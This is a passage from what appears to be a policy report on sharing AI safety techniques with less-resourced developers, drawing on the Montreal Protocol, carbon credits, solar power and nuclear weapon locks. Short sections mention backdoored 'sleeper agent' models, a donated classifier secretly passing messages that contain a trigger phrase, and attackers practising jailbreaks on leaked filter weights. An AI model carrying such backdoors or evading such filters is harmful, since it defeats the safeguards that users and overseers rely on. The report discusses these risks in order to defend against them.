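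Several other factors helped CFC substitutes spread. Consumers began boycotting CFC sprays in the 1970s, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few producers to regulate. Those companies could also earn money from the substitutes. The first substitutes were more expensive than CFCs, but cyclopentane and the flammable coolant isobutane eventually became cheaper. Exporters had to convert to sell refrigerators in Europe, and UNEP notes that some companies switched to HFCs with their own money.

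China and India are the best evidence that the fund helped. Both stayed out of the treaty until governments agreed to create the fund, then China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. UNIDO later estimated that China was making 14 million of the world's 72 million refrigerators a year, and that production in fast-growing countries was rising by 15% annually. If those factories had kept using CFCs, they could have undone much of the progress elsewhere. Trade restrictions might eventually have brought both countries in without the fund, but each year of delay would have added more equipment that leaked CFCs.

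The Multilateral Fund therefore probably mattered most for getting large countries to join and helping smaller manufacturers meet the deadlines. It did less to create the substitutes. Its estimate of its climate benefit is too generous. The fund puts its cost at $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided, and developing countries' avoided emissions from 1995 to 2021 at 51.1 billion tonnes. Multiplying the two gives about $3.6 billion, close to the fund's total spending, so the fund seems to have taken credit for every tonne, including those that trade rules or falling prices would have prevented.

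The fund also paid for some technology that didn't last. Gacol's proposed coolant, HFC-134a, is one of the gases countries must now cut under the Kigali Amendment. Companies that converted to HFCs can receive money to convert again, according to UNEP. In one such project, the Bangladeshi refrigerator maker Walton is replacing HFC-134a with isobutane, and The Financial Express reports that the company is matching the grant. Paying twice was probably better than waiting for a perfect substitute while CFCs destroyed more ozone. But UNIDO's engineers followed the technology closely enough to promote flammable gases early, which saved many companies a second conversion.

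### The return of CFC-11

In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so someone was almost certainly making new CFC-11.

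*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) combined air measurements from South Korea and Japan with weather models to look for the source of the rise in emissions. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

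The fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production. But a grant for closing known factories doesn't stop someone from opening a secret one. Chinese foam makers told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam.

China's authorities inspected foam makers and shut illegal production sites, and the fund's committee responded with several decisions, as IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) recounts. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to roughly their earlier level. The episode exposed weak national reporting, but it also showed that scientists could detect cheating without anyone's permission and that the government responsible would act on the evidence.

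Governments have been slow to fill the gaps in monitoring. According to the Multilateral Fund, its Executive Committee waited until 2026 to set aside $9.25 million for three regional pilot projects and $1.8 million to keep three stations running. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) accepts that developing countries are ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, but warns that production has exceeded consumption every year since 2014. Exports or stockpiles might explain the gap. The briefing also criticises the committee for leaving too much of its budget unspent.

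### What the Clean Development Mechanism paid for

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. A rich country could meet part of its target by buying credits from projects in poorer countries, such as a wind farm in India. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that the project had supposedly prevented. Many people hoped the projects would also bring new technology, but a project didn't have to transfer any to earn credits.

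Researchers measured transfer mostly by reading the documents that developers submitted to register their projects. In *The Clean Development Mechanism and the International Diffusion of Technologies* (2008), Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière examined 644 projects and counted the import of equipment, knowledge or both as transfer. They found it in 43% of the projects, and those projects accounted for 84% of the expected emissions cuts. In *Analysis of technology transfer in CDM projects* (2009), Seres, Haites and Murphy looked at 3,296 registered and proposed projects. Developers claimed some transfer in about 36% of them, and those projects accounted for 59% of the expected cuts.

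These figures are hard to interpret. Developers wrote the documents to get approval, so they had a reason to describe an ordinary purchase as technology transfer. Some may also have not mentioned transfer because they weren't required to. The studies generally couldn't check whether local staff had learned anything.

Das (2011) used a stricter test in *Technology transfer under the clean development mechanism*, asking what recipients would be able to do afterwards. She found transfer in 265 of 1,000 projects. In 259 of those, the learning was limited to operating and maintaining imported equipment, which doesn't help recipients adapt it or build their own.

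The money also went mainly to places that already attracted investment. SDG Action's *Is clean technology transfer an empty promise?* reports that most of it went to larger markets such as China and only around 5% to African countries. Buyers wanted cheap credits, and a large factory in China could supply more of them than a village in Malawi.

The cheapest credits came from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making the coolant HCFC-22. Under the CDM's rules, each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits. If a factory produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of HCFC-22, it could earn 351 credits per tonne of coolant. At an assumed €10 per credit, that is €3,510, possibly more than the coolant itself was worth. Wara (2007) estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* that these projects would earn €4.7 billion in credits for work that cost less than €100 million.

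Factories therefore had a reason to make more HCFC-22, which itself harms the ozone layer, or to run their equipment so that it produced more HFC-23 as waste. The CDM's rules limited this by excluding new factories and capping the credits. But *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that two plants produced less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it and more when they could. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

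The Kigali Amendment now requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, and the Multilateral Fund helps pay for it. TEAP lists projects the committee has approved in Argentina and Mexico. Because the fund pays the cost of destroying the gas rather than a market price for every tonne, a factory has much less to gain from producing more of it.

### How solar power became cheap

In 2000 Germany guaranteed the owners of new solar panels about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour they supplied, for 20 years. This was several times the ordinary price of electricity, and German consumers paid the difference through their bills. Japan had already subsidised rooftop panels, and Spain, Italy and others followed. Manufacturers could now expect enough customers to justify building large factories.

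Chinese companies built most of the solar panels. *Innovation and international technology transfer* (De la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2011) identifies two main ways these companies learned the business. They bought production machines from competing suppliers abroad, and much of the knowledge was built into those machines. They gained the rest by recruiting skilled people from the Chinese diaspora. Suntech's founder, for example, had trained at a leading solar laboratory in Australia.

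Cheap loans, local government support and, later, a huge home market helped these companies grow. The International Energy Agency's *Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) estimates that China had invested over $50 billion in new manufacturing capacity since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and accounted for more than 80% of production at every stage. That investment is about 5,000 times the CTCN's yearly income.

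Solar panels cost roughly $4 per watt in 2008, about $0.80 in 2013 and little more than $0.10 in 2024. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 90% between 2010 and 2023, from $0.46 to $0.044 per kilowatt-hour. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 1,800 by the end of 2024. Each doubling of cumulative production has cut panel prices by about a fifth, so German subsidies, which increased production, eventually made panels cheaper for everyone.

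Very little of solar's spread came through the UN technology bodies, and prices were already falling fast before those bodies existed. The CDM supported some solar projects, but they earned only a small share of its credits. According to the research group Ember, Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted to avoid expensive and unreliable grid power.

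But most countries received panels rather than the ability to make them. SDG Action distinguishes this "diffusion" from the transfer of knowledge, and notes that other countries have struggled to copy China's success. The distinction hardly matters for cutting emissions, but it matters more to a government that wants its own industry or worries about depending on one supplier.

### Were patents an obstacle?

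Patents don't seem to have held back solar power much. *Intellectual Property and Access to Clean Energy Technologies in Developing Countries* (Barton, 2007) found that the basic solar, wind and biofuel technologies had long been out of patent, and that competition between different designs limited what owners of newer patents could charge. The Chinese companies could also buy complete production lines, which fits this conclusion.

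The ozone treaty provides a better example of a real obstacle. In a case study for UNCTAD, Watal (2000) reported that an Indian company that wanted to manufacture HFC-134a was quoted $25 million for the technology, far more than Indian industry considered reasonable. The few companies that knew how to make the chemical had little wish to create a competitor. This affected companies that wanted to make HFC-134a much more than those that wanted to use it. A refrigerator factory could buy the chemical, and the fund could pay for any licences the factory needed. Flammable coolants also offered a way round the problem. Greenpeace started the first project to make refrigerators with them in 1992 and let others copy the design freely.

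Perrone (2022), in *Technology Transfer and Climate Change*, argues that much of the difficulty in transferring technology lies outside patents. Companies own most of the technology that developing countries import, and private contracts determine what those companies share. A company can refuse to explain a process even after the patent on it has expired. Perrone also cites OECD figures showing that 58% of regional trade agreements signed between 2010 and 2018 prohibit governments from requiring technology transfer. SDG Action attributes part of China's success in clean technology to such requirements and to joint ventures. Both seem to have mattered less for solar panels than for wind turbines and cars, but countries that have signed agreements prohibiting these requirements can't easily repeat China's approach.

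Developing countries' own assessments mostly point to other barriers. Yu (2024), in *Technology Transfer to Support Just Transitions Towards Sustainable Development in Developing Countries*, lists the main ones as a lack of finance, gaps in policy and law, and a shortage of technical expertise. Yu still recommends voluntary patent pools, in which owners agree to license their inventions together. Patent pools could help with particular products, but they wouldn't have given Gacol's engineers the skills to redesign a refrigerator.

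### Conditions for wide adoption

A refrigerator maker in Lagos was going to lose its supply of CFCs, and a household in Lahore could save money by buying solar panels, so both had a reason to switch that would outlast any aid programme. CDM projects often depended on carbon credits, so the reason to invest in them could disappear when the credit price fell. The CTCN's studies and plans don't by themselves change what a company must do or what it pays.

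Ozone and solar technology also spread further because someone paid for the switch. The Multilateral Fund bought the tank and the gas detectors, and German consumers paid for solar panels when they were still expensive. A ministry with a CTCN study usually still has to find money elsewhere to adopt the technology.

Ozone and solar technology spread further because recipients could use what they received. A solar panel came with the know-how built in, and engineers helped recipients redesign refrigerators until they could manage alone. An AI filter can spread rather like a solar panel, but learning to judge a test transcript is closer to redesigning a refrigerator because it takes continued help.

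Outsiders could measure the results, which also helped, although the CDM shows that measurement is not enough. Its buyers paid for tonnes of emissions reductions, so projects supplied those reductions whether or not anyone learned a new skill. The number of producers seems less important, because a few companies made CFCs while many made solar panels.

AI safety meets these conditions only in part. Most less-resourced developers face no deadline for adopting safety techniques and lose no customers if they don't adopt them. There is also no equivalent of air sampling to reveal that a developer has skipped its safety tests.

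## What happened when nuclear states shared safety technology?

A refrigerator factory could learn to use cyclopentane without finding out anything that threatened its teachers, but some AI safety techniques are more sensitive. The closest precedent for sharing them is probably nuclear weapons safety. The United States has sometimes helped rivals protect their weapons, because an accidental launch or a stolen bomb would endanger Americans too. It told the Soviet Union about its early weapon locks and worked closely with Russian engineers after the Cold War, but it refused to give lock technology to China and Pakistan.

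### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Later versions take codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses or an attempt to bypass the lock.

An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming until it has moved as it would in a real attack. For a missile warhead, that means accelerating hard, falling freely and then slowing down. A thief would therefore need the missile as well as the warhead.

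The locks were a response to lax control of American weapons in Europe. Around 1960, inspectors at a German airfield found a German pilot in the cockpit of a plane loaded with American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One of the inspectors, the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew, argued for locks in a 1961 memo. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy then ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands.

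Even the United States, which invented coded locks for nuclear weapons, was slow to use them. Its armed forces took until about 1976 to finish fitting them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the unlock code at American missile silos had been eight zeros, which the Air Force denied.

### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases to examine why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not others. The last column of the table lists political circumstances that could also explain the outcomes.

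| Recipient | Techniques | Contact between engineers | Outcome | Political circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared | Both sides feared accidental war |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Some, under tight government control | Withheld | American fears of spying and of Chinese links to other countries' weapons programmes |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Withheld | Laws against helping new nuclear powers |
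| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Frequent | Shared | Fear of theft and accidents after the Soviet collapse |

Ding argues that simple techniques can be shared by explaining the idea behind them. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans had put a coded switch in the arming circuit, they could design their own. American officials could explain the principle without revealing how any particular weapon worked, and the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, did so in a public speech in December 1962.

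Modern locks are harder to share. Designers build them deep inside the warhead, so the people who install one need to know the weapon well. They also need tacit knowledge from engineers who have done it before, and each side may learn about the other's weapons while they work together. Ding concludes that governments share complex techniques only when regular contact has already built trust between their engineers.

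It isn't clear what the Soviets did with the idea. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that they showed no interest when Americans approached them in 1971 and that they relied on people watching other people. But a Soviet general, Anatoli Gribkov, implied that they had technical controls at some point. The Soviet case shows that information about a simple technique can move between enemies, but it is weak evidence that the recipient will use it.

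### What regular contact achieved

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives the best account of the Chinese case in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He recounts that contact worked well for the less sensitive task of guarding and accounting for nuclear material. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long visits to American laboratories to study it. They later laid the foundation of China's system, starting with its two nuclear power plants.

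Contact also changed what the recipients wanted. When Hecker brought up nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues said it wasn't a problem in China. They changed their minds after several visits and workshops. American and Chinese organisations then improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The approaching Games must have helped, but a manual probably wouldn't have persuaded people who saw no need for one.

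On weapons safety, however, the US Department of Energy refused China's request for help with PALs. Agnew had brought the request home after visiting China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s. The principle behind PALs had been public for 20 years, so the Chinese engineers presumably wanted more than the idea. This fits Ding's argument that transferring complex techniques requires direct help.

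Hecker visited China's weapons laboratory in 1994 and found its scientists candid and keen to cooperate, including on weapons safety. But the State Department limited the resulting programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies and White House offices oversaw it, and the Los Alamos scientists lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons designers.

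In 1999, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China's government then broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and the programme ended. Before contact resumed, a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. According to Hecker, the American official in charge could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The two countries later cooperated on civilian nuclear security, but the weapons laboratories never resumed their earlier relationship.

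Hecker helped build the programme and regrets its end, so he may overrate what it could have achieved. He also describes a drawback of contact. In his view, Chinese scientists were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and organised research than in particular secrets, and China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. Engineers who teach safety in person can't easily avoid teaching visitors how a good laboratory works.

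### The fear of a kill switch

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. Many government nuclear experts favoured offering permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, because they considered Pakistan's weapons among the most vulnerable to terrorists. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report on why the United States didn't share them. Some American officials worried that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that the technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Americans disable Pakistan's weapons.

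Pakistan's suspicion was reasonable, because it could not easily have proved that a complex foreign device had no hidden function. To reassure Pakistan by explaining every part, the Americans would have had to reveal more of their own design.

Pakistan also didn't want to expose its weaknesses. Someone who knows where a country stores its weapons and how it protects them can use this to plan an attack. The United States spent almost $100 million over six years helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), but critics questioned whether the help had worked, because Pakistan withheld important details.

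American assistance still seems to have helped. In *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, Lewis (2010) judged that it had left the arsenal largely safe and secure in peacetime. Outsiders can't check that judgement directly, but it suggests that a donor can do useful work even when it must withhold the most sensitive technology and the recipient won't show it everything.

### Trust or politics?

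Ding's four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, especially since he chose them and the United States is the donor in all four. None involves a basic technique that the United States withheld. His explanation also covers only whether governments shared a technique, not whether sharing it prevented accidents or thefts.

Politics could account for much of the pattern. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials wanted to keep Russian weapons out of the wrong hands, and Russia's laboratories were short of money. Russia also had less to learn than China did. Hecker notes that the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, and China about 45. He describes the work with Russia as cooperation between peers, whereas China would have had more to gain. American and Russian scientists also mostly shared procedures and general methods rather than weapon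 designs, and avoiding the hardest material may partly explain their success.

The Chinese case fits Ding's theory poorly because the engineers were beginning to trust each other when the US government stopped them from going further. Officials feared espionage and had some reason to. In 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, though it thought China had probably used the information to inform its own designs rather than to copy American warheads.

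The law explains the refusal to Pakistan better than the refusal to China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other countries make or acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear power. China first tested one in 1964 and Pakistan in 1998. The Department of Energy cited the treaty when it turned down China's request, but this ban wouldn't have applied to China. American law may still have been an obstacle, but officials evidently had more discretion over China than they implied.

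Hecker and his colleagues suspected by 1994 that Russia had helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusal didn't keep the technology from China. Russian and Chinese weapons scientists had started working together in about 1992, so contact between engineers may have made the transfer possible, as Ding would expect. But the two governments were becoming friendlier, which could also explain it.

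Most plausibly, both conditions matter. Governments have to want the transfer, and engineers have to know each other well enough to carry it out. The two are connected because governments decide whether engineers may meet.

### Do safer weapons invite bigger risks?

Some people worry that a country with safer weapons will handle them less cautiously, just as a driver with better brakes might go faster. Economists call this risk compensation. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons might move them closer to a border or hand them to more junior officers.

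According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending US nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until plans were under way for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed", so he expected to send more. American commanders came to accept the locks because these let them spread their weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them.

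Pakistan's experience shows that withholding safety technology doesn't guarantee caution. Pakistan developed the Nasr, a short-range battlefield nuclear missile, without American weapon locks (PALs). The Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes Pakistani officials who say the missile is meant to deter a limited Indian attack. Pakistan had a military reason to want the missile however good its locks were, though better locks might have led it to deploy more missiles.

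Risk compensation would have to be very large to cancel the whole benefit of a good lock. If a lock cuts each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by 90%, a country would have to deploy ten times as many weapons to return to the original risk. The greater concern is risks that a PAL doesn't reduce, such as a president ordering a nuclear attack in a panic. Weapons near the front may make such an order more likely.

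Similarly, an AI developer with a good filter may feel able to offer a more capable model. The filter would reduce misuse of the developer's service, but it wouldn't protect anyone if someone stole the weights.

### What carries over to AI software

Most evaluation software resembles the early locks, but it is even easier to share. Soviet engineers who heard about PALs still had to build one, while a developer can download Inspect and run it. Anthropic's model-specific probes are more like the later locks, because the donor's engineers would need access to the recipient's model or would have to teach the recipient's staff to build the probe.

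The fear of backdoors partly carries over to AI. A suspicious recipient can read a test program's source code and run it offline, but can't read a classifier the same way because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A donated classifier could in principle let through any message containing a secret phrase. Recipients could reduce this risk by training the classifier themselves, using a published method and examples they had checked, or by using classifiers from two unrelated donors.

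Recipients can also keep the results of ordinary tests private, which Pakistan couldn't do with an inspection by American experts. But a developer that wants help interpreting the results has to show an outsider where its model fails. A company like Z.ai may hesitate to show that to an engineer from a competitor or a foreign government.

Two other differences make the AI problem harder. Governments want control over their own weapons, so China asked for locks on them unprompted, but an AI developer gains much less from a filter that mainly protects other people. There are also far more AI developers than nuclear powers. Five visitors could start a national system when China had only two nuclear power plants, but no donor could host engineers from thousands of small teams for months. Long visits are more realistic for the open-weight laboratories, which are few and work on the most dangerous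 models.

Those laboratories also face the most political suspicion. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL precedent to argue that Americans may again want, for their own sake, to make a competitor safer. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and cooperate on risk-management procedures or incident reporting. That would reveal little, but it would not solve technical problems such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking skills.

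RAND also argues that later cooperation might depend on contact between experts now. In the Chinese nuclear case, the first scientific delegation visited Los Alamos in 1978, but a formal programme between the weapons laboratories began only 16 years later, and one political scandal ended it. Unofficial contact has proved more durable. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has derailed official American and Chinese engagement on the subject, but experts from the two countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

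## How could shared safety techniques do harm?

A safety technique can do harm when people misuse it or apply it poorly. Someone can learn dangerous knowledge from a test meant to detect it, and a government can use a filter for weapons questions to block political ones. Precautions against one harm can also worsen another. For example, keeping a test secret protects the dangerous information in it but makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the test is poor.

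### Tests that reveal dangerous knowledge

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, experts have to write questions about the subject and record the correct answers. Anyone who obtains a detailed test therefore gets some of the experts' knowledge.

The way evaluators run a test can be as sensitive as its questions. They try to get the model's best performance because an attacker would do the same. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their models' standing instructions. Test scores also let anyone who wants to build a dangerous model measure their progress. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI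 share*, adds that leaked results could point attackers towards approaches they hadn't considered.

In 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues tried to make a test that was safe to publish. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover material close to the most dangerous knowledge, such as the science someone would need to learn first. Experts checked the questions, and the team removed any that were too sensitive before release. The test relies on the assumption that a model that does badly on this related material probably doesn't know the dangerous material either.

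WMDP let any developer run a basic check, but O'Brien and colleagues, who used its biology questions to test their filtered models, later found that a model could answer some of them from superficial clues in the answer options. Li and colleagues also published a method for making models forget the material WMDP covers, but Łucki and colleagues soon showed that a little unrelated retraining brings most of it back.

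Makers of harder tests have been less open. Götting and colleagues' Virology Capabilities Test (2025) asks about practical laboratory problems, which are closer to what an attacker would struggle with. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The team published a description of the test but not the full set of questions.

A donor can run a secret test on a developer's model and report the scores, so the developer can benefit without seeing the test. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments that keep the questions private during such tests. This removes most of the danger, but the developer doesn't learn how to write or interpret its own tests. The developer must also trust the donor enough to share the model before release.

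### Alignment methods that improve the product

Training a model to follow instructions well makes it safer but also easier to sell. InstructGPT's preference training did more to make people prefer the model's answers than to make those answers less toxic, and OpenAI then used a similar method to train ChatGPT. A government that shares alignment methods might therefore help a foreign competitor more than it improves safety.

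Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two ways shared research could do harm. It could make the world's best models more capable, or help a rival catch up with the leader. Neither is much of a concern for most less-resourced developers. If preference training helps UlizaMama give pregnant women clearer answers, that is a benefit. The concern is more serious for a company such as Moonshot AI, whose models are already good at hacking.

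Moonshot AI's engineers don't need a donor to teach them preference training, because the basic methods are already public. The methods worth protecting are unpublished ones, such as a leading laboratory's latest way of keeping an AI agent on task for several days. Such a method might prevent accidents, but it would also be very valuable to a competitor. A cautious donor could focus on sharing output filters and data filtering, which don't make a model more capable.

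### Filters that become tools of censorship

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard follows a written policy, which makes it easy to adopt but also easy to abuse. An official could replace a rule about explosives with one about criticism of the president, without retraining the model. Monitoring software could then record who wrote the criticism.

China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services show how similar safety work and censorship can look. Companies must prepare a list of at least 10,000 keywords and at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set meant to be refused. The 31 risks listed in the requirements include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also inciting people to subvert the state.

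The main argument for sharing filters anyway is that censors already have good alternatives. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users seemed to be developing a tool to monitor social media for discussion of Chinese politics. The users had fixed the code with ChatGPT, but the tool appeared to run on other companies' models. Any capable language model can sort messages by a written rule, so withholding gpt-oss-safeguard would protect few people.

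This argument is weaker for small languages. A government that has no software to read posts in a minority language could gain a lot from a classifier and thousands of labelled examples in that language, but many regional-language developers need the same things. Donors could reduce the risk by paying for examples of narrow harms, such as dangerous medical advice, rather than broad ones such as extremism, which a government can define to suit itself. They could also help with monitoring only if the developer deletes ordinary conversations after a few weeks.

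### Defences that attackers can study

Someone who repeatedly attacks a filter on Anthropic's servers may lose their account. With a copy of the filter, the same person could make millions of attempts in private and use only the successful ones.

Attacks developed on one model can work on others. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open-weight models, then tried them on closed models whose inner workings they couldn't see. The attacks succeeded about half the time against GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time against Claude 2. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment showed that practising on a public model can help an attacker against a private one.

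Security engineers usually hold that a defence should still work after its design becomes public, as a good lock does. Publication also lets honest people find flaws, as Anthropic's public contest did. But a lock's owner can keep the key secret, whereas an attacker who has a classifier's weights has everything needed to practise on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the training method and let each recipient train its own classifier, although Zou's results suggest that some attacks would still work on many of them.

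Most less-resourced developers lack the staff to train their own classifier, so many would install the same one, and a single leaked attack could defeat it everywhere. Without the shared classifier, though, most of these teams would have no filter at all, and most of the misuse a small service faces probably comes from careless users and amateurs.

### Safety work that gives false assurance

Bad safety work can be worse than none if people rely on it. A health ministry might stop having nurses review a chatbot's answers because the chatbot passed a test, even though the test was in English and the patients write in Swahili.

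*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. The researchers gave several dozen models capability scores, based on standard tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning, and compared these with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. On about half of the benchmarks, safety scores rose closely with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety without having done any safety work. On WMDP, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more of the hazardous material.

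A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable model gives patients fewer false answers, the patients benefit whatever the cause. But a good score is only weak evidence that the developer's safety work achieved anything, or that the model would be honest under pressure. Some of the same researchers tried to separate honesty from ability in the 2025 MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when it has a reason to lie. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest.

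Sharing tests widely can make their scores less reliable. Bucknall and colleagues note that a model's score can be inflated when its training data overlaps with the test, and a published test can easily end up in the next model's training data. Small teams are also less likely to have someone who would notice the overlap.

The basic precautions take little effort. A donor can hold back some test questions, replace them regularly, and report a model's general ability alongside its safety scores. A recipient can check a new filter by sending it 100 messages that it should block, which would immediately expose a filter that never flags anything.

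### How risky is cooperation between rivals?

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas in which rival countries might work together: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting accidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

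| Area | Makes the best models more capable | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

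Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the most suitable areas, but they don't rule out the other two. They think general testing software such as Inspect and Project Moonshot probably reveals nothing sensitive. Rivals could also cooperate on tests for false or biased content and leave out tests related to weapons.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the researchers did not try to estimate the benefits. Protocols were rated safest partly because they mostly contain common knowledge. They might help a developer that has never planned for an accident, but they wouldn't help Z.ai much. The ratings also don't cover alignment methods as a separate area, so they are not enough to decide whether to share those methods.

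### What should governments share with partners?

Thurnherr's proposal is about what the UK and US AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries. These two institutes know more than most because the leading companies let them test models, sometimes before release.

Thurnherr suggests that the institutes ask whether a piece of information might include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they should share it by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the wider group, though they might still tell a close ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

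By this method, it is a "no brainer" to share testing software, standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. The "gray area" includes detailed testing methods, unfinished research and forecasts of what future models will be able to do. "High trust" information includes model weights, access to unreleased models and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, which could show a thief where to look.

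Information can change category over time. Test results for an unreleased model are "high trust" before the release but only "gray area" afterwards, when competitors can examine the model themselves. A transfer programme could likewise open up older material as it becomes less sensitive.

The proposal covers a small group of government bodies that can get to know one another, so it doesn't address sharing with less-resourced developers. A detailed test that is safe to give to Japan's institute may not be safe to give to 2,000 start-ups. Thurnherr also assumes that the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. If the law required companies to hand over information, the institutes would have less reason to worry about losing access, but leaks would be just as harmful.

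### What do US export controls allow?

Most of the leading laboratories are American, so US export law would limit what they could give to a transfer programme. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. These rules treat published research, private know-how and access to a running model differently.

Published material is the easiest to share. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* generally excludes unclassified technology and software from the export regulations once anyone can obtain them and pass them on freely. Posting them on a public website is enough. BIS's *Part 734* also exempts the results of fundamental research, university teaching and work on technical standards. An American laboratory can therefore publish a test toolkit or a training method even though Z.ai will be able to download it.

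Private know-how is harder to share when it concerns a controlled subject, such as how to produce a dangerous pathogen. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that confidential test results usually don't count as published. If an American evaluator shows such results to a Canadian colleague in the same San Francisco office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. A licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks.

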